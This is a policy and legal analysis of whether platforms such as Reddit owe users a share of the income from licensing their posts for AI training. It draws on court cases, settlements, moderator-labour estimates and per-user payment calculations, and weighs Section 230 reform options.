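A federal judge in California did reach a similar result in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google* (2016). To open a Gmail account, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano had to type two distorted words. One checked that she was human, and the other came from a scanned text that Google wanted to transcribe. She argued that Google was getting free labour. The judge dismissed the case, reasoning in part that a free email account was worth more than a few seconds of typing. A platform could likewise argue that a free account is worth more than Ana's post.

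### Profits from data that users didn't agree to give

The best authority for users is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020). Facebook had recorded which other websites users visited after they logged out. It argued that the users had suffered no injury because they had not planned to sell their browsing histories and the histories had lost no value.

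The court disagreed, holding that under California law people can have a stake in profits a company unjustly earned from their data, even if they lost nothing. The plaintiffs had alleged that each person's browsing history was worth $52 a year to Facebook, according to JD Supra, and the court found this allegation enough to let them sue.

Ana could cite this ruling to show that she has a stake in the money, but she would still have to show that the platform earned it *unjustly*. Facebook's users said they had never agreed to the tracking, whereas Ana put her post on a public page and gave the platform permission to license it. The ruling came at an early stage and awarded the users nothing, and the court upheld the dismissal of their contract claims. Facebook settled the case for $90 million in 2022.

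Google lost a similar case before a San Francisco jury in September 2025. It had collected data about what people did in apps even though they had switched off a setting to prevent this. The jury awarded about $425 million on behalf of some 98 million people, or a little over $4 each. The users' expert had based his estimate of damages on the $3 a month that Google paid volunteers who let it track them. The judge later refused to add a share of Google's profits.

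These cases would help users whose posts a platform sold after they had opted out, or whose deleted posts or private messages it sold. They do little for a user whose public post was sold to a developer under terms she had accepted.

### The right of publicity

California's publicity statute applies when someone knowingly uses another person's name, voice, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. The plaintiff must show an injury and can recover at least $750.

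In 2011 Facebook began showing "Sponsored Stories". If a user clicked "Like" on a company's page, her friends might see an advertisement for the company with her name and profile picture. Angel Fraley had liked Rosetta Stone's page to get a free demonstration of its language-learning software. She and other users sued Facebook.

In *Fraley v. Facebook* (December 2011), Facebook claimed Section 230 immunity because the users had supplied the "Likes". Judge Lucy Koh rejected that defence, reasoning that Facebook had helped create the content by turning an ordinary action into a commercial endorsement that the user never gave. She dismissed the users' unjust enrichment claim but allowed their publicity claim to proceed.

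Facebook agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in 2013 after rejecting an earlier version that paid users nothing. About 600,000 of the roughly 150 million class members filed claims, and they received $15 each. If everyone had filed, the fund would have paid about 13 cents each before lawyers' fees.

Other judges have followed Koh's reasoning. In *Judge v. Academia* (May 2026), a professor sued a paper-sharing site that had emailed other scholars to say he had mentioned their work, then invited them to pay to see the mention. According to Goldman's *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230*, the court rejected the site's Section 230 defence and quoted *Fraley*. Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026) reported that in March 2026 another federal judge in California let a former teacher pursue part of a similar case against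 Ancestry over its use of yearbook likenesses to promote subscriptions.

All three companies allegedly used people's identities to attract customers, whereas an AI developer buys Ana's post for its text and has little use for her name. Reddit's users also license their usernames and likenesses along with their posts, which gives the platform a consent defence. Ana would have a much better case if the platform advertised its archive with her photograph and a line from her post, unless its terms clearly permitted it.

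### Copyright

Ana has no copyright claim against a platform or developer that stays within the licence she granted. To win, she would have to show that one of them went beyond it, for example because she posted under old terms that didn't cover training, or because the developer used her post in a way its contract with the platform didn't allow.

A user who posted a 400-word complaint about a builder would also need to register the copyright before suing. Unless she registered it before the copying began or within three months of publication, she could recover only her losses and the infringer's profits. The market value of such a complaint is close to nothing.

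The Copyright Office lets an author register up to 50 short online texts in one application for $65 if each has at least 50 words and she published them all within three months. But very few people who post on forums have any reason to do this.

The largest payment by an AI developer to writers so far shows how much registration matters. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train Claude. Judge Alsup, who also decided *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. After Alsup retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

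The settlement pays about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books it covers, according to AP (2026). The judge set aside roughly $101.5 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). Claimants could expect about 70% of the money in a first round of payments in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

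Most of the pirated files earned their authors nothing. Anthropic had downloaded about five million from the pirate library LibGen and two million from another, PiLiMi, according to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation. Some were duplicates or foreign editions, but many books were excluded because nobody had registered their copyright in time. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* calls the requirement for a standard book number essentially unfair to authors whose work had none.

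The table applies the class definition, as given in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, to Ana's post.

| Condition for payment | Does Ana's post meet it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic downloaded the work from LibGen or PiLiMi | No |
| The work has a standard book number (ISBN) or an Amazon number (ASIN) | No |
| Someone registered it within five years of publication | No, unless she does so in time |
| Someone registered it before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication | No |
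| The claimant owns the exclusive right to copy it | Yes |

The settlement also compensates authors for piracy, not for training, which Alsup had held to be fair use. A developer that licenses Reddit's archive hasn't pirated anything. Ana might have a claim against a developer that scraped her post, but the developer would argue fair use, and Alsup's ruling on training would support that defence. Reddit could not have claimed under the settlement for its users' posts, because its licence to them is non-exclusive.

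Some creators have avoided the registration problem by suing under other parts of copyright law. YouTube creators are suing Snap, the maker of Snapchat, for allegedly bypassing YouTube's technical protections to collect training videos. They argue that those protections cover their videos regardless of registration, according to ClassAction.org's *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully 'Scrapes' Content From YouTube to Train AI*. Others rely on § 1202 of the DMCA, which forbids removing information that identifies a work's author and allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. A 3D artist sued Meta under this section over art used for AI training. A California federal judge dismissed the claim in August 2026 but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Reddit's user agreement largely rules out § 1202 claims by its users.

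### Photobucket and the sale of old photographs

The lawsuit closest to Ana's complaint concerns Photobucket, a photo hosting service popular in the 2000s. Most users left after it raised its prices in 2017, but it kept their pictures. In 2024 it emailed these former users asking whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. Those who clicked a link, even to delete, saw new terms that let Photobucket extract biometric information, such as the geometry of a face, for AI. Users who didn't opt out within 45 days would give Photobucket the right to sell that information.

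Photobucket users and one person who appeared in their pictures sued the company in a Colorado federal court in December 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Sued for Training AI With Photos Without Consent* (2024) reported that they alleged it had violated biometric privacy, consumer protection and copyright laws by using more than 13 billion photographs to train AI systems. In its motion to dismiss, Photobucket (2025) argued that the dispute was hypothetical because the claims rested on its alleged wish to license a limited set of photographs. It says it never went ahead with the licensing.

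On 10 March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer ruled that the plaintiffs could seek a court order but not damages, according to Goldman's *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*. He sent most of one plaintiff's claims to private arbitration and paused the rest of the case until the arbitration ends. No later ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. If the order stands, the plaintiffs might stop Photobucket from selling their pictures, but they won't receive any money.

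The plaintiffs' biometric claims also require Photobucket to have dealt in their facial data. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, the strongest such law, forbids companies to sell or profit from biometric data and lets people recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Plaintiffs must still show that the sale affected them personally. In June 2025 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a claim of this kind against a graduation photography company because the graduates hadn't shown that it did (Bloomberg Law's *Candid Color Systems Narrows Privacy Suit Over Graduation Photos* (2025)). The Illinois law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help Ana, though it might help people in pictures that a platform sells.

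### Clearview AI and a stake in the company

Clearview AI copied photographs of people from public websites, including social media, and built a search engine that identifies a person from a single picture. People in the photographs sued. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so in 2023 they agreed to a settlement much closer to a share of the proceeds than anything Ana could get from the other cases here.

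Under the settlement, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The class's lawyers valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million.

The settlement gave each person in Illinois ten shares of that money, each person in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. On 13 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and neighbouring states, threw out the settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026). The court explained that everyone who had approved the deal on the class's behalf lived in one of those four states, and that nobody had negotiated solely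 for the people with one share. None of the eight original representatives had agreed to the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them.

With help from the advocacy group Public Citizen, two members of the nationwide class had objected that the deal made victims depend on the growth of the business they wanted to stop. The Seventh Circuit didn't find this a reason to reject the settlement. It accepted that a class can take an uncertain stake in a company instead of cash, so a user class could in principle negotiate a similar arrangement with a platform or AI developer. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* described the settlement as novel.

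The reasons for the unequal shares are discouraging for Ana. Illinois residents could sue under a statute with fixed damages, while the rest of the country had only an unjust enrichment claim, which Judge David Hamilton called speculative because Clearview had scraped public photographs rather than hacking anyone. Unjust enrichment rules also vary from state to state, which makes a nationwide case hard to try. Reddit's users have an advantage there, because their agreement applies California law to nearly all of them, but the same agreement contains the licence that defeats the claim.

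### Moderators and unpaid work

Moderating a forum is closer to a job than posting in one. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay at least $7.25 an hour, and workers can't waive this by agreement. Balasubramani had hoped the Huffington Post case would address the law on unpaid internships, but the bloggers didn't bring a wage claim.

In the 1990s, AOL relied on thousands of volunteers called community leaders, who hosted chat rooms and moderated message boards. They received free accounts, which were valuable when customers paid by the hour. AOL made them apply, take training, work scheduled shifts and file reports. In 1999 two former volunteers, Kelly Hallissey and Brian Williams, sued for the minimum wage. A federal judge in New York let the case proceed in 2006, and AOL settled in 2010 for a reported $15 million, so no court decided whether the volunteers were employees.

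Courts look at the economic reality of the relationship, including whether the worker expected something in return. In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), the Supreme Court held that people working in a religious foundation's commercial businesses were employees because they depended on the foundation for food, clothing and shelter, even though they insisted they were volunteers.

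Reddit's moderators would have a harder case than AOL's volunteers. The moderators choose their own hours, report to no supervisor, and get nothing free that other users pay for. Their best evidence would be Reddit's response to the protests of June 2023, when thousands of forums closed over new charges for its API. The company told moderators that it could replace those who refused to reopen. Employers have that kind of control over workers, but any host that can remove a volunteer has it too.

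Moderators who won would receive wages for hours worked in the last two years, or three if the violation was wilful. They would not get a share of a licensing deal, although a platform facing a large wage bill might find it cheaper to negotiate a share with them. Someone who only posts, as Ana does, has no realistic wage claim.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Claims this small depend on class actions, which many companies' terms forbid. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause that barred class claims, and held that federal law overrode California's rule against such waivers in small consumer cases.

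A company must still show that the user accepted the clause, and the Photobucket plaintiffs got different results depending on what they had signed. One had last logged in in 2014, under terms that treated "continued use" as acceptance of any changes. Brimmer held that leaving photographs in an abandoned account wasn't use, so the 2024 arbitration clause didn't bind him. Niki Hughes had last logged in no later than 2011, but her 2006 terms advised her to check the website for changes. Brimmer held that she should have done so, and that the clause bound her. Goldman couldn't find a meaningful difference between the two, and thought it wild to expect anyone to keep checking for 13 years. His criticism is fair, and the ruling is hard to reconcile with *Douglas v. Talk America*, where the Ninth Circuit held that customers have no duty to check for changes. Hughes's husband had no account and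 appeared only in pictures she had uploaded, so the clause didn't bind him.

Active users have less room to argue. National Law Review reported that a court sent a privacy suit against the gaming platform Roblox to arbitration because the sign-up screen displayed the terms clearly below the button and the plaintiffs kept using the service. However, companies can't always bind users to new terms after someone sues. Academia's terms already contained an arbitration clause, but the judge held that the professor had never accepted it. During his lawsuit, the company made members click "Agree" to revised terms, which also let it use their names in advertising. The judge refused to let the changes affect the people the professor was suing for, partly because Academia hadn't explained that the arbitration clause had not previously bound them.

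Platforms' terms differ in how much they restrict users' access to the courts. Reddit's 2024 agreement appears to have no arbitration clause and sends disputes to courts in San Francisco, so the licence is a bigger obstacle for its users than the procedure. X's terms also send disputes to court, but users waive class actions and jury trials. A waiver without an arbitration clause may be easier to challenge in California, because the Supreme Court's ruling protected only waivers in arbitration agreements. However, X's terms have applied Texas law since late 2024, which makes that challenge less likely to succeed.

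Users can sometimes pressure a company by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, since the company usually pays most of the fees for each one. But they need to do more than sign people up. In March 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to order arbitration for 5,628 people who accused Major League Baseball's media company of sharing their viewing histories with Facebook, because their sworn statements contained too little detail, according to National Law Review's *Swing and Miss* (2026).

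## Should users be paid, and how much would each receive?

Ana would probably lose in court, but the platform might still owe her something as a matter of fairness. The moral arguments for sharing the income are better than the legal claims, but some of them better support a right to refuse or payments to moderators than a payment to every user. The payments would also be small. If Reddit divided all its licensing income among its daily users, each would receive a little over a dollar a year.

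### Posts as work

In *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argued that people who produce data for technology companies are unpaid workers. The same year, Weyl, the technologist Jaron Lanier and three co-authors turned the idea into a research programme in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They observed that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whoever collects it. If companies treated it as labour instead, more of the gains would go to users, who would have a reason to supply more and better data.

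Enjoyment alone doesn't settle whether users should be paid, since plenty of people enjoy their paid work. The obvious objection to paying them is that posting is a leisure activity. Ana, for example, chose to write about her builder to warn her neighbours.

The authors' stronger point is about bargaining power. A user deals alone with a very large company and seldom knows what her data is worth. They studied a Microsoft programme that gave people loyalty points for searching with Bing, and estimated that active members hardly changed how much they searched when the reward changed. They inferred that a big company can pay very little without losing much data. The result also weakens their claim that payment would bring in much more data, at least from people who already search.

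Klimes raises two other objections in *A constructive critique of data as labor*. Companies might pay more for rich people's data because rich people spend more, and putting a price on everything people do could change how they think about love and community. Both objections apply more to records of clicks and purchases than to posts. The value of a good guide to fixing a gutter, for example, doesn't depend on how rich its author is.

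### Ownership, consent and risk

Users own the copyright in much of what Reddit sells, which is an argument for paying them. An agent who sells a photographer's picture, for example, normally passes on part of the price. The objection is that Ana granted a royalty-free licence and lost nothing by it, since she can still license the post to anyone else. In practice that right is worth almost nothing to her, because AI developers buy archives and only the platform can assemble one. Owners can give things away, though, so the ownership argument depends on whether Ana had a real choice about granting the licence.

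A user had little chance to negotiate payment, especially if she posted before anyone was buying forum posts to train chatbots. A Brookings article arguing for data as labour described this as a missing market. A defender of the platform could reply that nobody negotiates a forum's terms, and that people who post on Reddit today do so under terms that mention AI training. That reply is fair for new posts but not for old ones.

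The best remedy for a lack of consent is to let users choose, as YouTube does with a setting that keeps outside companies from training on a video unless its creator agrees. Platforms might then have to offer users money to agree.

Another argument for paying users is that a platform shouldn't keep all the income from licensing their content when it doesn't bear a publisher's risks. Publishers check what they print, can be liable for it, and pay authors. When HarperCollins licensed some of its books for AI training in late 2024, it offered authors $2,500 a title, half of the fee, and let them refuse. Reddit keeps the whole fee for licensing its users' posts, and Section 230 protects it from most claims over those posts.

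Reddit has taken other risks, though. It spent two decades building the site and lost $484 million as recently as 2024. Ana can answer that some of the legal risk has moved to her, because she alone is liable to the builder and has promised to cover Reddit's losses. But the shield does the most harm to the builder, who can't recover from the platform. If the shield makes the income undeserved, a fund for people injured by posts would be a better response than paying the users who wrote them.

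### The case against paying

**Users already get a free service.** In a public radio story on WVPE's website, a reporter calculated that free online services had provided about $130 in value, including help with a sink for which a plumber would have charged at least $100.

However, advertising already pays for that service. Rijo put Reddit's gross margin at 91.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so the direct costs of running the site were about 8.5% of revenue. That is roughly $2 a year for each daily user, while advertising alone brings in more than $22. Ana may be getting a good deal, since the service may be worth far more to her than it costs to run, but the platform doesn't need the licensing money to provide it.

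One objection to paying users is that the value lies in the sorting, the votes and the scale. Ana's post is worth next to nothing outside a feed of billions of items, which is a good reason not to pay her much for it. But users cast the votes and volunteer moderators do much of the sorting, so the objection is a poor reason to pay them nothing as a group.

Any one post adds almost nothing to a model trained on billions of them. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that extra data eventually adds little to a fixed task, but argue that larger datasets let models take on harder tasks, so the returns may fall slowly or even rise. That supports the value of users' data in bulk, but not the value of one post. A better reply to the objection that each post adds so little is that users are worth much more together than the sum of what each adds, because Reddit would have no archive to sell if they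 all withdrew their posts.

A single post can also matter when a chatbot looks something up. If a homeowner asks about the builder, Ana's warning may be the only relevant source, and the developer can record that its software fetched her post. Payment per use is therefore more practical for search than for training. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Reddit wanted AI developers to pay more when its posts were more useful in AI answers.

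**Payment invites spam and discourages volunteers.** Quora, a question-and-answer site, began paying people to ask questions in 2018, and its users complained about a flood of trivial ones. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found Reddit accounts that posted around ten million comments a month, far more than any person could write. A scheme that paid per comment would pay the owners of those accounts the most.

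The effect of payment on volunteers is less clear. The sociologist Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors would reduce both the supply and the safety of blood, but later field experiments found that small rewards often increased donations without reducing safety. A platform could avoid much of the spam that payment would encourage by paying only for posts written before it announced the scheme.

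**AI developers may be entitled to train without paying anyone.** If courts agree with Judge Alsup that training is fair use, developers will be paying platforms mainly for fast access, permission to display posts and avoiding lawsuits. Users could still ask for part of that money, because their writing makes the access worth buying. But the income could shrink quickly once Reddit's current contracts run out in early 2027. A platform that shared its licensing income would be wise to promise users a percentage rather than a fixed sum.

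### What each user would receive

Reddit's total revenue was about $3.09 billion in the year to September 2026, of which $2.92 billion came from advertising, according to Rijo's quarterly figures. Subtracting $15 million, the 2023 level of other revenue, from the remaining $166 million leaves about $150 million for licensing. The calculations below use that figure and assume, generously, that Reddit keeps none of it.

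Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, so an equal split would give each of them $1.15 a year. That probably overstates the payment, because different people visit on different days. PPC Land (2026) reports that 471.6 million people used Reddit weekly at the end of 2025, and an equal split among them would give each person 32 cents a year.

Many of these people write nothing. Only 50.7 million of the daily users at the end of 2025 were logged in, and users must log in to post. For a weighted split, suppose that the busiest fifth of logged-in users write 80% of the material and receive 80% of the money. This assumption is plausible. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* found that comments become more concentrated among the most active users as a forum grows, though the trend slows in very large forums.

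| How Reddit divides the money | Number of people | Each person's share per year |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing income, equally among daily users | 130.3 million | $1.15 |
| Licensing income, equally among logged-in daily users | 50.7 million | $2.96 |
| Weighted split: busiest fifth of logged-in users | 10.1 million | $11.83 |
| Weighted split: other logged-in users | 40.6 million | $0.74 |
| A tenth of licensing income, equally among active moderators | 21,522 | $697 |
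| For comparison: all advertising income, equally among daily users | 130.3 million | $22.44 |

The number of moderators dates from 2020 and has probably grown since, which would reduce their share.

Reddit could also pay the same amount for every post and comment. The archive holds 26 billion of them, so each would earn about six-tenths of a cent a year. Ana would get that much for her complaint, and someone who had written 5,000 comments would get about $29. The owner of an account that posted ten million comments in one month would get nearly $58,000 a year for them.

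Reddit earns almost 20 times as much per user from advertising as from licensing. If users deserve a share of licensing income because their posts make the site valuable, the same reasoning seems to apply to advertising income. Splitting all the advertising money equally would give each daily user less than $2 a month. To pay each one $100 a year, Reddit would need $13 billion, about four times its total revenue.

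These sums are far smaller than some advocates of payment have suggested. Lanier estimated that a household of four could earn about $20,000 a year from its data. Technology Liberation Front's *How do you value data?* (2019) put this at $10.95 for every hour a person spends on social media and considered it too high. Lanier's estimate covers all the data a household produces, not just its posts, but Reddit's entire revenue is only about $24 a year per daily user.

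Distributing such small amounts would also be expensive. Reddit would need the names, bank details and perhaps tax information of people who post under pseudonyms, many of whom would rather stay anonymous than collect a dollar. If users had to claim their money, most wouldn't. In the *Fraley v. Facebook* settlement, about 0.4% of eligible people filed claims. If the same proportion of Reddit's daily users filed, each claimant would get almost $290 and everyone else would get nothing.

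### What moderators' work is worth

Moderators have a stronger claim to payment than ordinary users. There are fewer of them, their work resembles a paid job, and researchers have estimated what that work would cost.

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) uses private activity logs from 126 Reddit forums, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 human moderators. The logs record when a moderator finished an action but not when she started it, so the paper measures the time between consecutive actions and treats any gap of more than 60 seconds as a break. It then uses public data to extend the results to the 21,522 moderators it counts as active across Reddit.

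They estimated that these moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate that American moderators advertised on the freelancing site UpWork, this came to $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. Other hourly rates gave totals between $1.0 million and $4.4 million.

The estimate is a minimum because the logs leave out answering messages, discussing difficult cases and writing moderation software. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements among moderators, still cites it as a minimum. The estimate implies that the average active moderator spent only about 78 seconds a day on logged actions, or eight hours a year. But the top 10% of moderators in the sample did 68% of the work and spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day on it. At $20 an hour, these moderators would earn between $365 and about $4,900 a year.

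Reddit could easily afford this, since the $3.4 million is about 2% of its current licensing income. If moderation has grown in line with the audience since 2020, when Reddit had 52 million daily users, the bill would now be about $8.5 million, or 6% of licensing income.

The cost of replacing moderators' hours differs from the value of their work to Reddit. If they stopped working, spam would make the posts less attractive to advertisers and AI developers. Li and colleagues say it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to measure how much advertising revenue moderators protect by removing a harmful post.

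Paying moderators would create legal problems. Paid moderators look more like employees, and a court might be more likely to treat them as the platform's agents. As the LiveJournal case showed, that can put the copyright safe harbour at risk. Grants to forums or better moderation software would carry less risk. Li and colleagues suggest that moderators ask for engineering work equal to the hours they volunteer.

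### Payment schemes that already exist

Shutterstock, whose contributors upload pictures to sell them, set up a Contributor Fund in 2022 for people whose images it licenses for AI training. It pays them according to how much of their work is in the datasets it sells. Shutterstock reportedly earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, but some contributors who published their payments had received less than a cent per image. Adobe also paid a bonus in 2023 to contributors whose stock images helped train its Firefly image generator.

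YouTube shares much larger sums. It generally gives creators 55% of the advertising income from ordinary videos, and said in September 2025 that it had paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion in four years. It can do this because it knows which advertisement ran with which video, and because it excludes channels with small audiences. If Reddit gave its daily users 55% of its licensing income, each would get 63 cents.

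X started sharing advertising income with popular accounts in 2023, based on the ads that appeared among the replies to their posts. Users complained that this rewarded people for provoking replies. In late 2024, X switched to basing payments on how much its paying subscribers engaged with a post, but people can still earn money by provoking those subscribers.

Reddit's Contributor Program pays eligible users based on their reputation scores and the awards that other users buy for their posts. Readers therefore fund the program, and a user whose posts are useful to AI developers but win no awards gets nothing from it.

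Reddit has also let some users buy shares, though this was a chance to invest rather than payment for their posts. When it went public in March 2024, it reserved about 8% of the shares on offer for a group that included selected users and moderators. They paid the same $34 as other investors. The price rose by as much as 60% on the first day, so someone who bought ten shares for $340 could have made about $200. But users needed an invitation and spare cash, and they took the risk that the price would fall.

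Collective licensing would give users more bargaining power. Songwriters' societies such as ASCAP license large catalogues for a single fee and divide the money according to how often people play each song. In September 2025, Reddit and several other companies backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites publish their terms for AI use, with a collective to negotiate for them. But the collective's members are websites, so any money would go to Reddit rather than to users like Ana.

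Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues propose a union that controls companies' access to its members' data and can call a strike. Under Reddit's terms, users have already granted an irrevocable licence to their old posts, so a union could withhold only new ones. Withholding new posts would still hurt a company that sells a live feed, but a very large number of people would have to stop posting.

### Data dividends

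A data dividend is a share of an AI system's profits paid to the people whose data trained it. Gavin Newsom, then governor of California, proposed one in 2019, but the state didn't adopt it. Later that year, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated how such payments might work.

The researchers trained models on ten simple tasks, such as detecting spam and judging credit risk. For each piece of training data, they estimated how much the model's error would change without it, then converted that change into a payment. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and 100 if one person gets everything. The index for US incomes was 39.1.

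The results depended heavily on the formula used to turn influence into money. One formula gave people nearly equal payments. Two others produced scores of around 80 in some cases. One of those paid nothing for data that made the model worse, and the other paid as much for harmful data as for helpful data. With one of these formulas, the median man in an income dataset received 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

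The tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews are most relevant to Reddit, because one person could write many reviews. Paying for each review produced very unequal results, mainly because a few people wrote so many. When the researchers instead based each payment on a person's total influence, the highest score was only 1.6. In that version, writing more didn't necessarily earn more, which would reduce the reward for spam.

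The method may not work for chatbots. For the simplest models, the estimates closely matched the true effect of removing data, with a correlation of 0.93, but for a small neural network the correlation was only 0.24. Large language models are neural networks many times bigger, so a payment to Ana based on such an estimate would be hard to defend.

Vincent and colleagues also consider pooling the money for public projects, which avoids valuing each person's data. That makes more sense for Reddit than sending each user a dollar. The $150 million is not far below what the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, spends in a year.

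### Credit and open access

Besides money, users could also receive credit for their posts. An AI developer can't credit everyone whose posts trained a model, but a chatbot that looks up Ana's post can name her and link to it. Reddit's users have waived any right to credit, so Reddit would have to require its licensees to give it. Some people who post about their health or their employer would prefer not to be named, so users should be able to choose whether to be credited.

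Open access would give the public something back for what users wrote, as Stack Overflow's licence does. Reddit is closing its free feeds, but it could give researchers and non-profit groups the same labelled feed it sells to AI developers, while still charging companies. But wider access makes it harder to ensure that everyone with a copy respects deletions, so researchers would have to accept the same deletion rules as paying customers.

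## What would happen if platforms had to choose between the shield and the sale?

Judge Alsup complained that X "wants it both ways". Congress could respond by withdrawing Section 230's protection from platforms that own their users' posts or sell them for AI training.

If platforms lost the shield only for owning user content, almost nothing would change. If they lost the whole shield for selling it, Reddit would almost certainly stop selling, and neither Ana nor the builder would gain much. No bill in the current Congress appears to force this choice, though one would restrict the sale more directly by requiring people's consent.

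### Losing the shield for owning posts

Suppose Section 230 no longer covered any post in which the platform owned the copyright or held an exclusive licence. Reddit, X, Meta, LinkedIn and YouTube would keep their protection, because users keep ownership and the platforms take non-exclusive licences. The rule would affect a few unusual sites, such as a property-listing database whose terms transfer the copyright in agents' photographs, and these sites could rewrite their terms. Congress would also have to exempt the thin copyright that a platform may hold in its arrangement of posts, or many platforms would lose the shield by accident.

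An ownership rule would also miss what troubled Alsup, because X was trying to keep scrapers away from posts it didn't own.

### Losing the shield for selling posts

The mildest rule about sales would remove the shield only from claims over the sale. The builder could then sue over the copy of Ana's post that the platform sent to an AI developer. He would still have to prove the rest of his defamation case, including that the delivery harmed him, so he probably wouldn't win much. But the platform would have a legal reason to take a post out of the feed once someone had shown it to be false, and it has little reason to under current law.

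A broader rule would remove the shield from every post the platform had sold, including the copy on its own site. Reddit licenses its archive in bulk, so it would lose protection for most of what it hosts. It could sell only older posts. In California, a person generally has one year from first publication to sue for defamation, so posts older than that carry less risk. But developers that use Reddit to answer questions about current events pay for new posts, and would have little reason to buy an archive that stopped a year ago.

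The harshest rule would remove Section 230 protection from all of a platform's posts once it sold any of them. Reddit would then have to weigh roughly $150 million a year in licensing income against legal protection for an advertising business that earns almost 20 times as much.

Licensing matters more to Reddit's profit than to its revenue, because a data feed costs little to supply. Licensing brought in perhaps $44 million in the third quarter, when Reddit's net income was $283 million, according to Rijo. Reddit would still give up that income to keep the shield. If each lawsuit that survived the early stages cost $100,000 to defend, 1,500 a year would use up all the licensing income. That is one lawsuit for every 2.7 million of the roughly four billion posts and comments that Reddit's users write each year, at the rate it reported in July. Damages would add to the cost.

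The shield has recently become somewhat less valuable. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so Meta and TikTok couldn't immediately appeal a ruling against them. More than 3,000 lawsuits against social media companies can now go ahead. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that early dismissal is the main benefit of Section 230, because the cost of fighting a lawsuit is enough to make a site delete lawful posts. He is right about the cost, but trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, and they usually would dismiss a defamation claim like the builder's.

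Craigslist's response to a 2018 law also suggests that Reddit would drop the deals. That year Congress removed the shield from some claims connected with sex trafficking and prostitution, and Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the vote. Like Reddit's data licensing, the ads were a small part of the business, and keeping them put the rest at risk.

### How platforms would get round a rule about sales

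Reddit could charge for its data feed without granting any copyright permission, leaving the developer to rely on fair use. If Congress closed that gap by treating any payment for access as a sale, the rule would also cover fees from companies that track what people say about brands. It would have to cover non-cash payment too, since Google's deal gave Reddit access to AI models as well as money.

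A platform could also move the sales to an affiliate. Reddit's licence from its users is transferable, so Reddit could transfer the licence to a sister company that hosted no user content and had no shield to lose. Congress could prevent this by treating companies under common ownership as a single company.

A rule that covered only sales would favour the largest companies, because Meta, Google and X's owner can train their own models on users' posts, while Reddit and Stack Overflow depend on outside buyers. A rule that also covered in-house training would be fairer, but it would have to distinguish chatbots from the spam filters and recommendation software that platforms also train on posts.

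A platform that dropped its deals would keep the shield, so the builder would be no better off. Ana might be slightly worse off, because scrapers could still copy her post from the web without making the promise to respect deletions that Reddit requires of its licensees. The platform would also have more reason to hide posts behind a login.

### Keeping the shield by sharing the money

Congress could let a platform that sold posts keep the shield if it shared the income with users. Reddit would probably accept. If it had to pass on 55%, as YouTube generally does with advertising income, it would pay about $82 million a year to protect its much larger advertising business.

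Someone would have to check that Reddit had paid its users. If courts did this, the builder's lawyer could demand Reddit's contracts and payment records before the judge decided whether the shield applied, and a dispute over one sentence about a deposit would turn into an audit of Reddit's payments. Reddit would lose the benefit of early dismissal even if it had paid every user in full.

A government agency could certify platforms each year instead. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, already sets the rates that internet radio stations pay for recorded music, and the non-profit SoundExchange distributes the money. But recordings have identifiable owners, and stations can count how often they play them. Reddit's users are pseudonymous, and nobody can measure what one post adds to a model. Officials who could withhold a certificate would also have power over companies that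 host much political speech.

Revenue sharing would also do nothing for the builder. If Congress wants to attach a condition to the shield, it would make more sense to choose one that addresses harm, such as a duty to remove a post after a court finds it defamatory.

### Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and small sites

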